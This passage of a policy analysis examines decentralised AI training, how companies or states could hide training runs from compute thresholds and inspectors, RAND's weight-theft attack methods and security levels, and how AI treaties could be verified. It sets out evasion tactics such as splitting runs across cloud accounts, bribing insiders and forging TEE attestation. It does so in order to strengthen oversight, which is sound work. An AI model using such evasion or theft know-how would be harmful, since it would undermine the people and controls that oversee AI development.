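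|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s | Training for about 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 sites at a time, each with at least eight B200s | Training for about 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 A100s in five US data centres | About 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place |

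Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed run by computing power. At least 70 participants contributed over its course, and none needed approval to join. Software scored each update by whether it improved the model, and a cryptocurrency network handled the rewards. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it is "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

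Lidin and colleagues report that the sites trained for 20 minutes and then paused for 70 seconds to exchange updates, on links limited to 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up. These figures are inconsistent, because each compressed update is about 2 GB, which takes more than two minutes to send at 110 Mbit/s, and each site also had to download the others' updates. The links were probably faster than stated. But if the sites had kept training during the exchange, the traffic would have averaged only about 13 Mbit/s up and 240 Mbit/s down, so the method doesn't need a data-centre network.

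Orion-100B has more parameters, but it was trained on a thousandth as much text and used about 1/700 of the computation. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents the run as a test of the system, which the company stopped after two days because of the cost. The run divided the model between machines, so each participant needed only one GPU. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how far such projects have come. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much bigger run on Covenant's former network.

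Rahman puts the training of Covenant-72B at about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The largest decentralised runs of 2025 were about the same size, and Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, then one of the leading models, had used about 1,000 times as much computing. Computing for frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year, so the gap between Covenant-72B and the best models of late 2026 is probably more than 1,000-fold.

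Large companies are also working on these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed by Google researchers that tolerates failed sites and mixed hardware. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and matched the quality of training in one data centre.

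### A hobbyist network

Limits on cluster size don't affect volunteers, since none of them owns a large cluster. Reporting rules are also hard to apply to them when no single developer is responsible for the training run. Kryś and colleagues worry most that a volunteer network would be hard to stop, because it could reorganise after losing a site and there would be no obvious person to hold accountable.

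A network that invites strangers to join isn't hidden, and it has trouble collecting enough chips. Cruz estimates that one Covenant-class site rents for about $50 an hour, so 20 of them cost $1,000 an hour, and few hobbyists can contribute even one. As an upper bound, Epoch AI looks at Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold and similar to GPT-4's training compute.

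### A company with ten cloud accounts

A company could instead divide a run among cloud providers so that none of them sees enough to report. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on H100s that each do 400 trillion useful operations per second, a company would need about 32,000 chips at one site. If it split the run among ten providers, with the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI gives for eight sites, it would need about 4,800 chips from each.

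Each provider would know that it had a big customer, but not that the customer had nine other accounts. Kryś and colleagues think that providers that shared information might detect the pattern from the volume of data and its destination addresses. The company could delay its exchanges to make the pattern harder to detect, or open the accounts under different names. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which leaves few exchanges to observe. Ansari adds that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when a run is spread across providers.

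The cost of splitting a training run over many sites is harder to hide. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the split run costs about $210 million, roughly $70 million more than the same run in one place. California's law sets penalties of up to $1 million for violations, so no sensible company would pay an extra $70 million just to avoid filing reports, but it might if the rule banned the run altogether.

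A company that doesn't trust cloud providers could buy the chips and hide them at small sites. Rahman simulated this with at most 16 H100s' worth of computing per site, 100 Mbit/s connections and up to two years to train. The hardware for a run of 10²⁵ operations on 34 sites would cost about $31 million, about three times the cost of centralised training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware.

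Rahman's simulations don't support the conclusion that such runs could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". Small sites force the developer to train a small model for far too long. By Rahman's own adjustment for this, the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only as good as one from a centralised run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The adjustment is uncertain and may be too harsh, but the simulations may be too optimistic in other ways, because Rahman fitted them to experiments with at most 16 copies and extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number.

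Thousands of sites also need thousands of deliveries, leases and repairs. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies for this reason, and they work on chips that owners already have. A register of chips also helps, because a less efficient training run needs more chips. But it misses unregistered chips, including smuggled ones, which the evader can mix with registered chips.

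### A state linking its own sites

A state can avoid most of the losses from slow links by laying its own fibre between data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Spreading the run this way gets round the limits of local power grids, but each site would still draw about 800 megawatts and be visible in satellite images. To hide the run, the state would have to use many small sites and accept the same losses as the company.

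A state would have some advantages in spreading training over many sites. It can exempt itself from domestic reporting, keep foreign inspectors out unless a treaty on secret facilities admits them, and punish staff who talk. Rahman therefore lowers the rating for whistleblower programmes from "high" to "low" when the evader is a state, and the rating for a chip register with location checks from "high" to "medium". Inspectors who found one site would need to act against the others quickly, because Decoupled DiLoCo can continue training after losing some of its sites.

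The table compares how the controls work against each evader.

| Control | Hobbyist network | Company splitting a run | State linking its own sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-size limit | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes if the sites are small |
| Networking cap | Escapes at 1 GB/s per chip | Escapes at 1 GB/s per chip | Escapes at 1 GB/s per chip |
| Reporting | Hard to say who must report | Escapes unless providers compare records | Can exempt itself at home |
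| Total chips | Binds tightly | Binds if a register covers most chips | Binds unless it can make or smuggle enough |
| Power | Hardly binds | Hardly binds at small sites | Exposes large sites, not small ones |
| Money | Binds tightly | Binds when evasion costs more than compliance | Binds least |

### Fixed thresholds and the moving frontier

Some writers see low-communication training as a direct threat to compute governance. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that it undermines the bottleneck that makes computing power governable. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*, a post by a company working on decentralized training, sees no core technical barrier to training by volunteers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* disagrees that the threat is already serious. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods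 change how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need, so export controls still matter. The largest companies can also adopt any improvements that come from the small networks.

Both sides can be right because they mostly discuss different goals. A regulator that wants to know who is training the most capable models can still see those runs for now, because they need more chips than anyone has managed to gather quietly. Keeping everyone below a fixed amount of computing is much harder. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Covenant-72B, a public project with about 20 sites at a time, used almost half that many.

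Later stages of training may be even easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Machines can generate these answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they rarely need to communicate. INTELLECT-2 improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way, using answers from more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI. A rule that counts only the first stage of training would miss this work, whether it happened at one site or many.

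Epoch AI found that the computing power used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass the EU's threshold around March 2027 and California's by early 2028, but wouldn't catch up with frontier runs until about 2031. Epoch AI doubts that the networks can attract enough chips to catch up this decade, though passing the two fixed thresholds would take far fewer.

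## Protecting model weights from theft

Someone who can't gather enough chips to train a leading model, at one site or many, can try to steal a finished one and pay only to run it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

The developer has an advantage over chip regulators because it holds the hardware and chooses the building, staff and software. An attacker has to get in from outside or get help from an insider. RAND's 2024 report is unusually explicit about the attacker, defining each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the grade of operation that level should stop.

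### Thirty-eight ways to steal a file

RAND's 38 methods of attack fall into nine groups, from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a method if it found a real case, if most experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for unpublished cases. The table shows RAND's scores for seven methods, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high).

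| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
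| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For these scores, RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection, the lowest level. It counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores are not the odds of losing the weights. A 5 for social engineering means that somebody at such a company will probably fall for a trick, but the attacker may still be far from obtaining the weights.

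At least nine of the methods score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text counts eight). They include planting a job candidate and working out a secret key from a machine's radio emissions. A developer defending only against criminals can leave these methods out of its plans.

### A bribed employee, from OC1 to OC5

An OC1 attacker has $1,000 and a few days, and an OC2 attacker has $10,000 and a few weeks. Both score 1 for bribery, probably because neither has much to offer a well-paid researcher or much time to find one who would accept.

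The score jumps to 4 at OC3. A criminal group with $1 million can offer substantial payment for help, and the grade also includes disgruntled employees, who may help without being paid. RAND scored each grade by its most capable member, so the 4 may not apply equally to criminal groups and disgruntled employees.

An OC4 operation also scores 4, but it has a year, specialists in recruiting people and a supply of false identities. RAND notes that recruiters don't have to admit to working for a foreign state. They might pose as transparency campaigners to an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast. Some employees won't recognise a bribe, for instance if a stranger pays them to try a new product. Appeals to belief have worked on intelligence professionals. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to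 US policy in Central America, and she spied inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

At OC5 the score is 5. The state has less need for bribes because it can train candidates before they apply for a job, and the same candidate may suit several AI companies.

Theft also becomes more likely as more people have access to the weights. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 63% for a developer with 1,000 such people and 3% for one with 30. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unrealistic or unjustified.

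### What separates the five levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of the main additions and roughly how they affect a bribed employee.

| Level | Main additions | Effect on a bribed employee |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor login, access controls, ordinary cloud security | Very little |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security tests | No copy on a laptop to take home, but the threat model leaves out insiders |
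| SL3 | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | Has to deceive or recruit colleagues |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, integrity tests of staff | Copies slowly and risks setting off alarms |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, only extremely reliable suppliers | Has to get the data out of a guarded room while someone watches |

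RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may already have a way through some of them. If an attacker had a 50% chance of passing each layer, a quarter of attacks would get through two layers, about 6% through four and 0.4% through eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off four of the eight layers, an attacker with that administrator's access has to pass only the other four.

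The experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. If the weights take up one terabyte and a leak should take at least a year, the developer must hold outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes per second, or 8,000 tokens per second at four bytes each. That is plenty for a few dozen researchers reading a model's answers. But a popular public service might send out a million tokens per second, and a thief who controlled all of that output could remove the weights in three days. The limit is therefore much more useful for a model that only the developer's own staff use.

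The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND is also less confident about SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, while systems at the first four levels can "likely thwart" theirs. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

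### Why a developer can't add SL5 late

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose members include security engineers from leading AI companies, is turning the top level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the parts that take longest to prepare. Its June 2026 update has 43 controls in ten families, which add to an existing US government catalogue.

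The weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", a group of machines in one building that run only code the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights in even if other defences fail. The enclave is inside a larger network with no outside connection, where researchers and AI systems run experiments. Both occupy rooms like those governments use for secret work, with radio shielding, interlocking doors and at least two cleared people present.

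Even an isolated network can leak. One of RAND's experts said that automated tests on classified networks found unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. This is a good reason to also limit how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights.

A developer can't add most of this in an emergency. Builders have to put the shielding in the walls, and chipmakers need years to add security features. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE), which an attacker with physical access can defeat. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise developers to approach chipmakers during chip design. They also doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

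The task force wants leading developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI able to build the next generation on its own may be only one to two years away. If either is right, developers could have the model most worth stealing before the facility meant to hold it is built.

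The output limit would also constrain automated research. At the illustrative 8,000 tokens per second, an enclave could serve only 160 AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each. A higher limit would allow more agents but also let a thief steal the weights faster.

Training across several sites is harder still, because any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Low-communication training would help only partly. If each step takes ten seconds, daily deliveries would mean 8,640 local steps between exchanges, about 17 times the 500 at which researchers found little waste. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily deliveries for reinforcement learning, though they call the idea speculative.

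### What developers have promised

The commitments that three leading developers had published by 2025 were well below SL5. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, quotes the list of attackers covered by Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This list is close to RAND's OC3, so the standard is roughly comparable to SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

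Unlike many feasibility claims, the policy specifies both the goal and the attackers, but it gives no probability of success. Anthropic would check whether its measures made it "highly protected" against most attempts. The reviewers wanted a probability and scored the policy 10% on that criterion.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo was harsher about two other developers. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework committed it to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo is the lead author of RAND's 2024 report and was arguing for a government security programme. The criticisms also concern written plans, and a company's actual security may be better or worse.

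Practice seems to have sometimes been worse. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this was likely to become less common. A developer that does this doesn't meet SL2, however secure its data centre is.

### When a conversation is the leak

A developer also has secrets that it can't lock in a server room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study one kind, algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A researcher can give away an important insight in a few sentences at a party, and a bandwidth limit can't prevent that.

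They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 methods of attack, six of which are specific to insights. These include coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, exploiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Some of the 44 methods need very little skill. The experts thought even an OC1 attacker could exploit exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to the same five grades of attacker. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that few people know a complete set. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with codewords, and ISL4 adds encryption between compartments and strict rules on foreign travel. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected insights and includes living quarters on site. These rules affect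 everyone who knows a secret, so they disrupt research more than guarding a file does.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated. A stolen training method can improve many later models if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Export controls on chips should therefore reduce the value of stolen insights more than that of stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer that thinks its weights are the likelier target might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

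### Weights in someone else's building

When a developer's weights run on a customer's machines or in a foreign data centre, the developer loses its main advantage and depends on a TEE in hardware that the possible thief controls. In a typical design, the developer's server checks an attestation report and sends the key for the weights only to a machine that passes. A machine's owner with a copied CPU key, as in TEE.fail, could forge the report and receive the key for the weights.

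The developer is then in a worse position than a chip regulator, because a thief has to succeed only once. At the illustrative prices used earlier, developing an attack and opening 10,000 chips would cost $210 million. Developing the same attack and opening one eight-chip server would cost about $10.2 million, roughly a twentieth of what Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train.

Encryption should protect the weights from a careless customer, who won't try to break it. A motivated company could copy a CPU key with about $1,000 of equipment, so the developer has to rely on the company's fear of losing its contract and being taken to court.

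A state that hosts the data centre could seize the machines, as Myanmar's army did when it sent soldiers into data centres during the 2021 coup. RAND scores a military takeover at only 2 even for OC5, and stresses that it would probably provoke retaliation. But RAND mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, whereas the host government faces fewer obstacles and might need only a court order to get its engineers into the building.

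### Attackers with AI help

RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially, and Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. RAND had scored attacks on the encryption or authentication that controls access at 1 for OC1 and OC2, and at only 3 for OC5. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 suggest that such attacks could become much more feasible.

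The two companies were testing unreleased models, which a hobbyist can't use. But models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models by months rather than years, and anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

AI help should change some of RAND's scores more than others. The 2024 scores for finding and using an unknown software flaw, 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, are probably too low now. AI helps less with getting past guards or carrying a drive out of a supervised room. A disgruntled employee may gain the most, since RAND assumed that insiders had good access but much less expertise than a criminal group, and AI can supply that expertise.

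Each grade still corresponds to the same security level, because RAND defines the grades by what an operation can do. If a hobbyist with an AI model can match ten experienced professionals working for several months, that hobbyist is running an OC3 operation, and the developer needs SL3. The budgets and the examples of typical attackers do go out of date, so a developer that chose SL2 because it expected only lone hackers should reconsider.

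Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because defenders have to evaluate new tools, get approval and coordinate before they can use them. That seems right for a large company with old software, but it is less convincing for a Weight Enclave, which runs very little code and whose owner may have the best model available.

The number of possible thieves may also grow. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls once someone has demonstrated it, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Cheaper reproduction also lets them wait for an open-weight model to catch up instead of stealing a leading one. A criminal might be more willing to wait than a state racing to automate AI research.

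### Whether SL5 costs too much progress

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, warn that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness. Nevo, who supports SL5, accepts that a developer puts itself at a disadvantage if it alone invests heavily in security, and estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The experts on insights generally agreed that strong security was both necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the expense.

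Whether SL5 helps a developer keep its lead depends on the size of the lead, how much SL5 reduces the chance of theft, and how much it slows research. As a rough calculation, suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival state, and a theft would wipe out that lead. If SL5 cut the yearly chance of theft from 50% to 10%, it would save an average of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months of lead per year. Slowing research by 20% would lose the same amount, so SL5 would help preserve the lead only if the slowdown were below 20%. With a two-month lead, the slowdown would have to be below 7%. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation ignores any harm the thief could do with the model, which may be the best reason to protect it.

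Nevo proposes developing the security tools now and deciding later whether to use them, since having the option doesn't by itself slow research. This is a good reply to the worry about speed, though the buildings still cost money. But under the task force's plan, activating SL5 could take six months. If the yearly chance of theft is 50%, the chance of theft during those six months is 29%, so the developer should start activating SL5 before it has trained the model it most wants to protect.

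## Verifying agreements between rival states

An agreement between rival states to limit AI training may require each to let the other's inspectors into its developers' buildings, because neither will accept limits if it thinks the other is ignoring them. A developer that spends heavily on keeping foreign spies away from its model weights will not want those inspectors there. The verification mechanisms then have to work against an inspected state that has physical access to the hardware, without helping the inspecting state steal anything.

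### When the inspected party is a government

A government that cheats on a treaty controls the police and courts that a company cheating a domestic regulator would have to hide from. It can declare a site secret, forbid staff to talk and deny inspectors visas, and it may control the factory that makes the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check rules on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Each state would declare its clusters and what it runs on them, including the weights, data and code. An inspected state that simply handed these over to its rival would give away what SL5 is supposed to protect.

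Rival states could verify an agreement using a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspecting state supplies and secures the computers. The inspected state controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, searches people on the way out and releases only a short result, such as pass or fail. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, though Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

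If inspectors catch a company breaking the rules, its government may say it didn't know. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, so that a failure to report could indicate complicity. That inference is reasonable for a cluster of 100,000 chips, but a government could honestly miss a much smaller one.

### Iraq's undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it regularly inspected the facilities that Iraq had declared. Its reports "did not indicate any significant diversions", a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). After the war, inspectors discovered an advanced weapons programme. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, they found thirty sites with nuclear activities, only one of which Iraq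 had declared.

IAEA inspections were designed to detect a state taking nuclear material from a declared facility, but Iraq did much of its work elsewhere. A later IAEA article blames "the whole community" for not recognising that verification must also look for undeclared activities. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. Inspectors also needed intelligence from national governments. An earlier IAEA article says that these governments held what little extra information existed in 1991 and passed on edited versions.

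An AI treaty would repeat the mistake if it put meters and attestation in every declared data centre but did little to find undeclared ones.

### Declared and secret clusters

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that inspectors have to check. A state can cheat on any of them.

| Claim | How a state might cheat | Ways to check |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work is what the chips really did | Describes a different training run | Repeat parts of the run; examine records from the chips or network |
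| The declared work follows the rules | Declares the run and hopes nobody notices forbidden data | Test the model and data on a trusted cluster |
| Declared clusters do no undeclared work | Runs a secret job on the same chips | Power meters, network taps, records from the chips |
| There are no secret clusters | Builds one elsewhere | Track chips from the factory; satellite images, whistleblowers, intelligence |

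A state that wants to avoid detection will cheat where the checks are weakest. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching cheating at declared clusters but only a 20% chance of finding a secret one, the agreement has about a 20% chance of catching a state that cheats carefully. Raising the 95% to 99% would not change that. A state could also combine small violations of several kinds, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below the one for the whole agreement.

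Tracking chips is the most promising check for secret clusters because it still works if the state hides the building or splits a run among many small sites. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories make them. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories making chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023. To track chips already in use, inspectors would first need a reliable total. Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled into China is so uncertain that if China declared 300,000 smuggled chips, American inspectors couldn't tell whether the list was complete or left out several hundred thousand.

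### How flexHEG would enforce a treaty

The designers of flexHEG, the plan to put a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure around each AI chip, had rival states in mind. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report on the design, describe it as a substitute for the trusted third party that international agreements usually lack. It would work roughly like this:

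1. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure, so it can read all the data and instructions that go in or out.
2. It compares them with rules in its firmware, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run.
3. It signs a statement that the run followed the rules, without revealing the model. It can also block a run that breaks them.
4. It accepts new rules only if enough of the authorised parties have signed them, for example five governments out of seven.
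5. If it doesn't receive an update within a set period, such as three months, it stops the chip.

To reduce the risk of spying, the design is open source and sends nothing out unless the chip's owner can review it.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unlikely. They estimate that chips with flexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Adding a device to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might be able to disconnect it more easily.

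### The attackers flexHEG has to resist

Petrie and Aarne's threat models for oversight and treaties differ in whether the attacker needs to hide as well as in its resources.

| Use | Attacker | People involved | What the enclosure must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company that cheats secretly | A small number of trusted employees | Show signs of tampering |
| Treaty verification | A state that cheats secretly | Perhaps hundreds of specialists | Show signs of tampering if the state alters many chips |
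| Treaty enforcement | A state that may break the treaty openly | Perhaps thousands of technical experts | Disable the chip before anyone can bypass the rules |

The company model may underestimate how many employees will keep a secret. Petrie and Aarne themselves mention Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of people. In a treaty, the inspected state may also have helped design the device.

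Proponents of flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) argue that it doesn't need to stop every attack, as long as most states would lose more than they gain by cheating. This standard is sensible, but their example of it is poor. They say that surprise inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention made secret violations less worthwhile, but the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

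### Sharing a device with a rival

Even a secure device is no use to a treaty if one side thinks the other has put a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals could examine an existing design together, develop a new one together or duplicate the important parts. With duplication, each bloc would make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. The circuit that compares the results could be protected by two enclosures, one inside the other, with each bloc making one. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

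Duplication makes it harder for one bloc to cheat but easier for it to cause a shutdown. That bloc could lock the other's chips by hiding a flaw in its own processor that makes it produce a mismatched result at a chosen moment.

Another proposal is for each bloc to build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since the builder has good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't extend this to guarantee processors, because the bloc that makes them could plant a flaw that restricts its rival's computing.

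Both sides would also have to watch the factories. The proposal includes representatives from each bloc on site, randomly chosen test laboratories and detailed examination of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, testers would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1% chance of examining a lone compromised device, which may be enough to steal a model.

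### Six layers and their assumptions

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each is meant to check all four claims without the others, so that a failure in one doesn't defeat the whole system. The layers depend on different assumptions about what a cheating state can't do.

| Layer | How it works | The cheating state can't... |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their work | Secretly break the features or plant a back door during manufacture |
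| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | Make forbidden traffic look like the declared work, or withhold encryption keys |
| Analogue sensors | Inspectors compare power use and other measurements with the declared work | Fake a convincing training record, or hide enough work within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff have regular contact with inspectors and may receive rewards | Do the work with only a few loyal people |
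| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Find enough staff who can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Keep its activities hidden from foreign intelligence services |

The sensor layer also needs a way to check a training record. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on chips they trust, and check whether the resulting weights approximately match the next saved copy. A dishonest developer might construct a false record that passes this test, so researchers are trying to develop other tests that would expose it.

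Relying on security features in the chips is especially risky when the inspected state makes its own chips. Replacing insecure chips is also expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors can add taps and sensors to existing chips and have both sides examine the designs, but they may need a device on every chip to keep the margin of error small.

The personnel layers need much less preparation. The published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, so many people would have to keep a similar project secret. But a state can choose people it trusts, watch them and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

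The six layers are less independent than they look. If each had a 20% chance of catching a violation and all were independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 74%. If good counter-intelligence made the three personnel layers succeed or fail together, the chance would fall to 59%. Secret clusters are a further problem for the chip layer, which relies on chips that block forbidden work. Older chips don't have that feature, so inspectors still have to find them some other way.

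Baker and colleagues found a plausible response to every problem they identified. But they expect states to be able to bypass the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices don't yet exist.

### The least mature mechanisms

Ansari's survey matches its 20 mechanisms to four uses: domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, multilateral treaties and industry self-regulation. Domestic regulators can already use cloud companies' billing records and cut off customers who break the rules. A multilateral treaty would depend much more on meters inside chips, proofs of training, flexHEG and off-switches, all of which still need research. The main exception is physical inspection, which could begin now.

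The evidence needed to verify an agreement depends partly on the assumed attacker. A domestic regulator can often rely on a cloud company's records because it can fine the company for lying. Rival states have no comparable power over each other, so they want evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's honesty.

Ansari estimates that the critical mechanisms will take at least six to eight years to develop and spread. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may become less concentrated, which would make it harder to require the mechanisms in every new chip. Ansari estimates that the opportunity to require them will end around 2032 to 2036. The ratings and dates are one author's judgement, but they are a good reason not to write a treaty that assumes the hardware is ready.

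*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in audits of AI companies. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, by how much an auditor can rule out.

| Level | Can detect | Can't detect | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Intentional concealment | Available |
| AAL-2 | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
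| AAL-3 | Most concealment, including major undisclosed runs | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion by several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new evasion methods, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor needs roughly AAL-2 to check a careless owner, AAL-3 to check a motivated company and AAL-4 to check a state. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" but say it "appears infeasible today". The dates for the top two levels assume significant investment soon after January 2026. They cover only technical readiness, whereas Ansari's estimate also includes the time for new hardware to spread. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found make the exception for cryptography more important.

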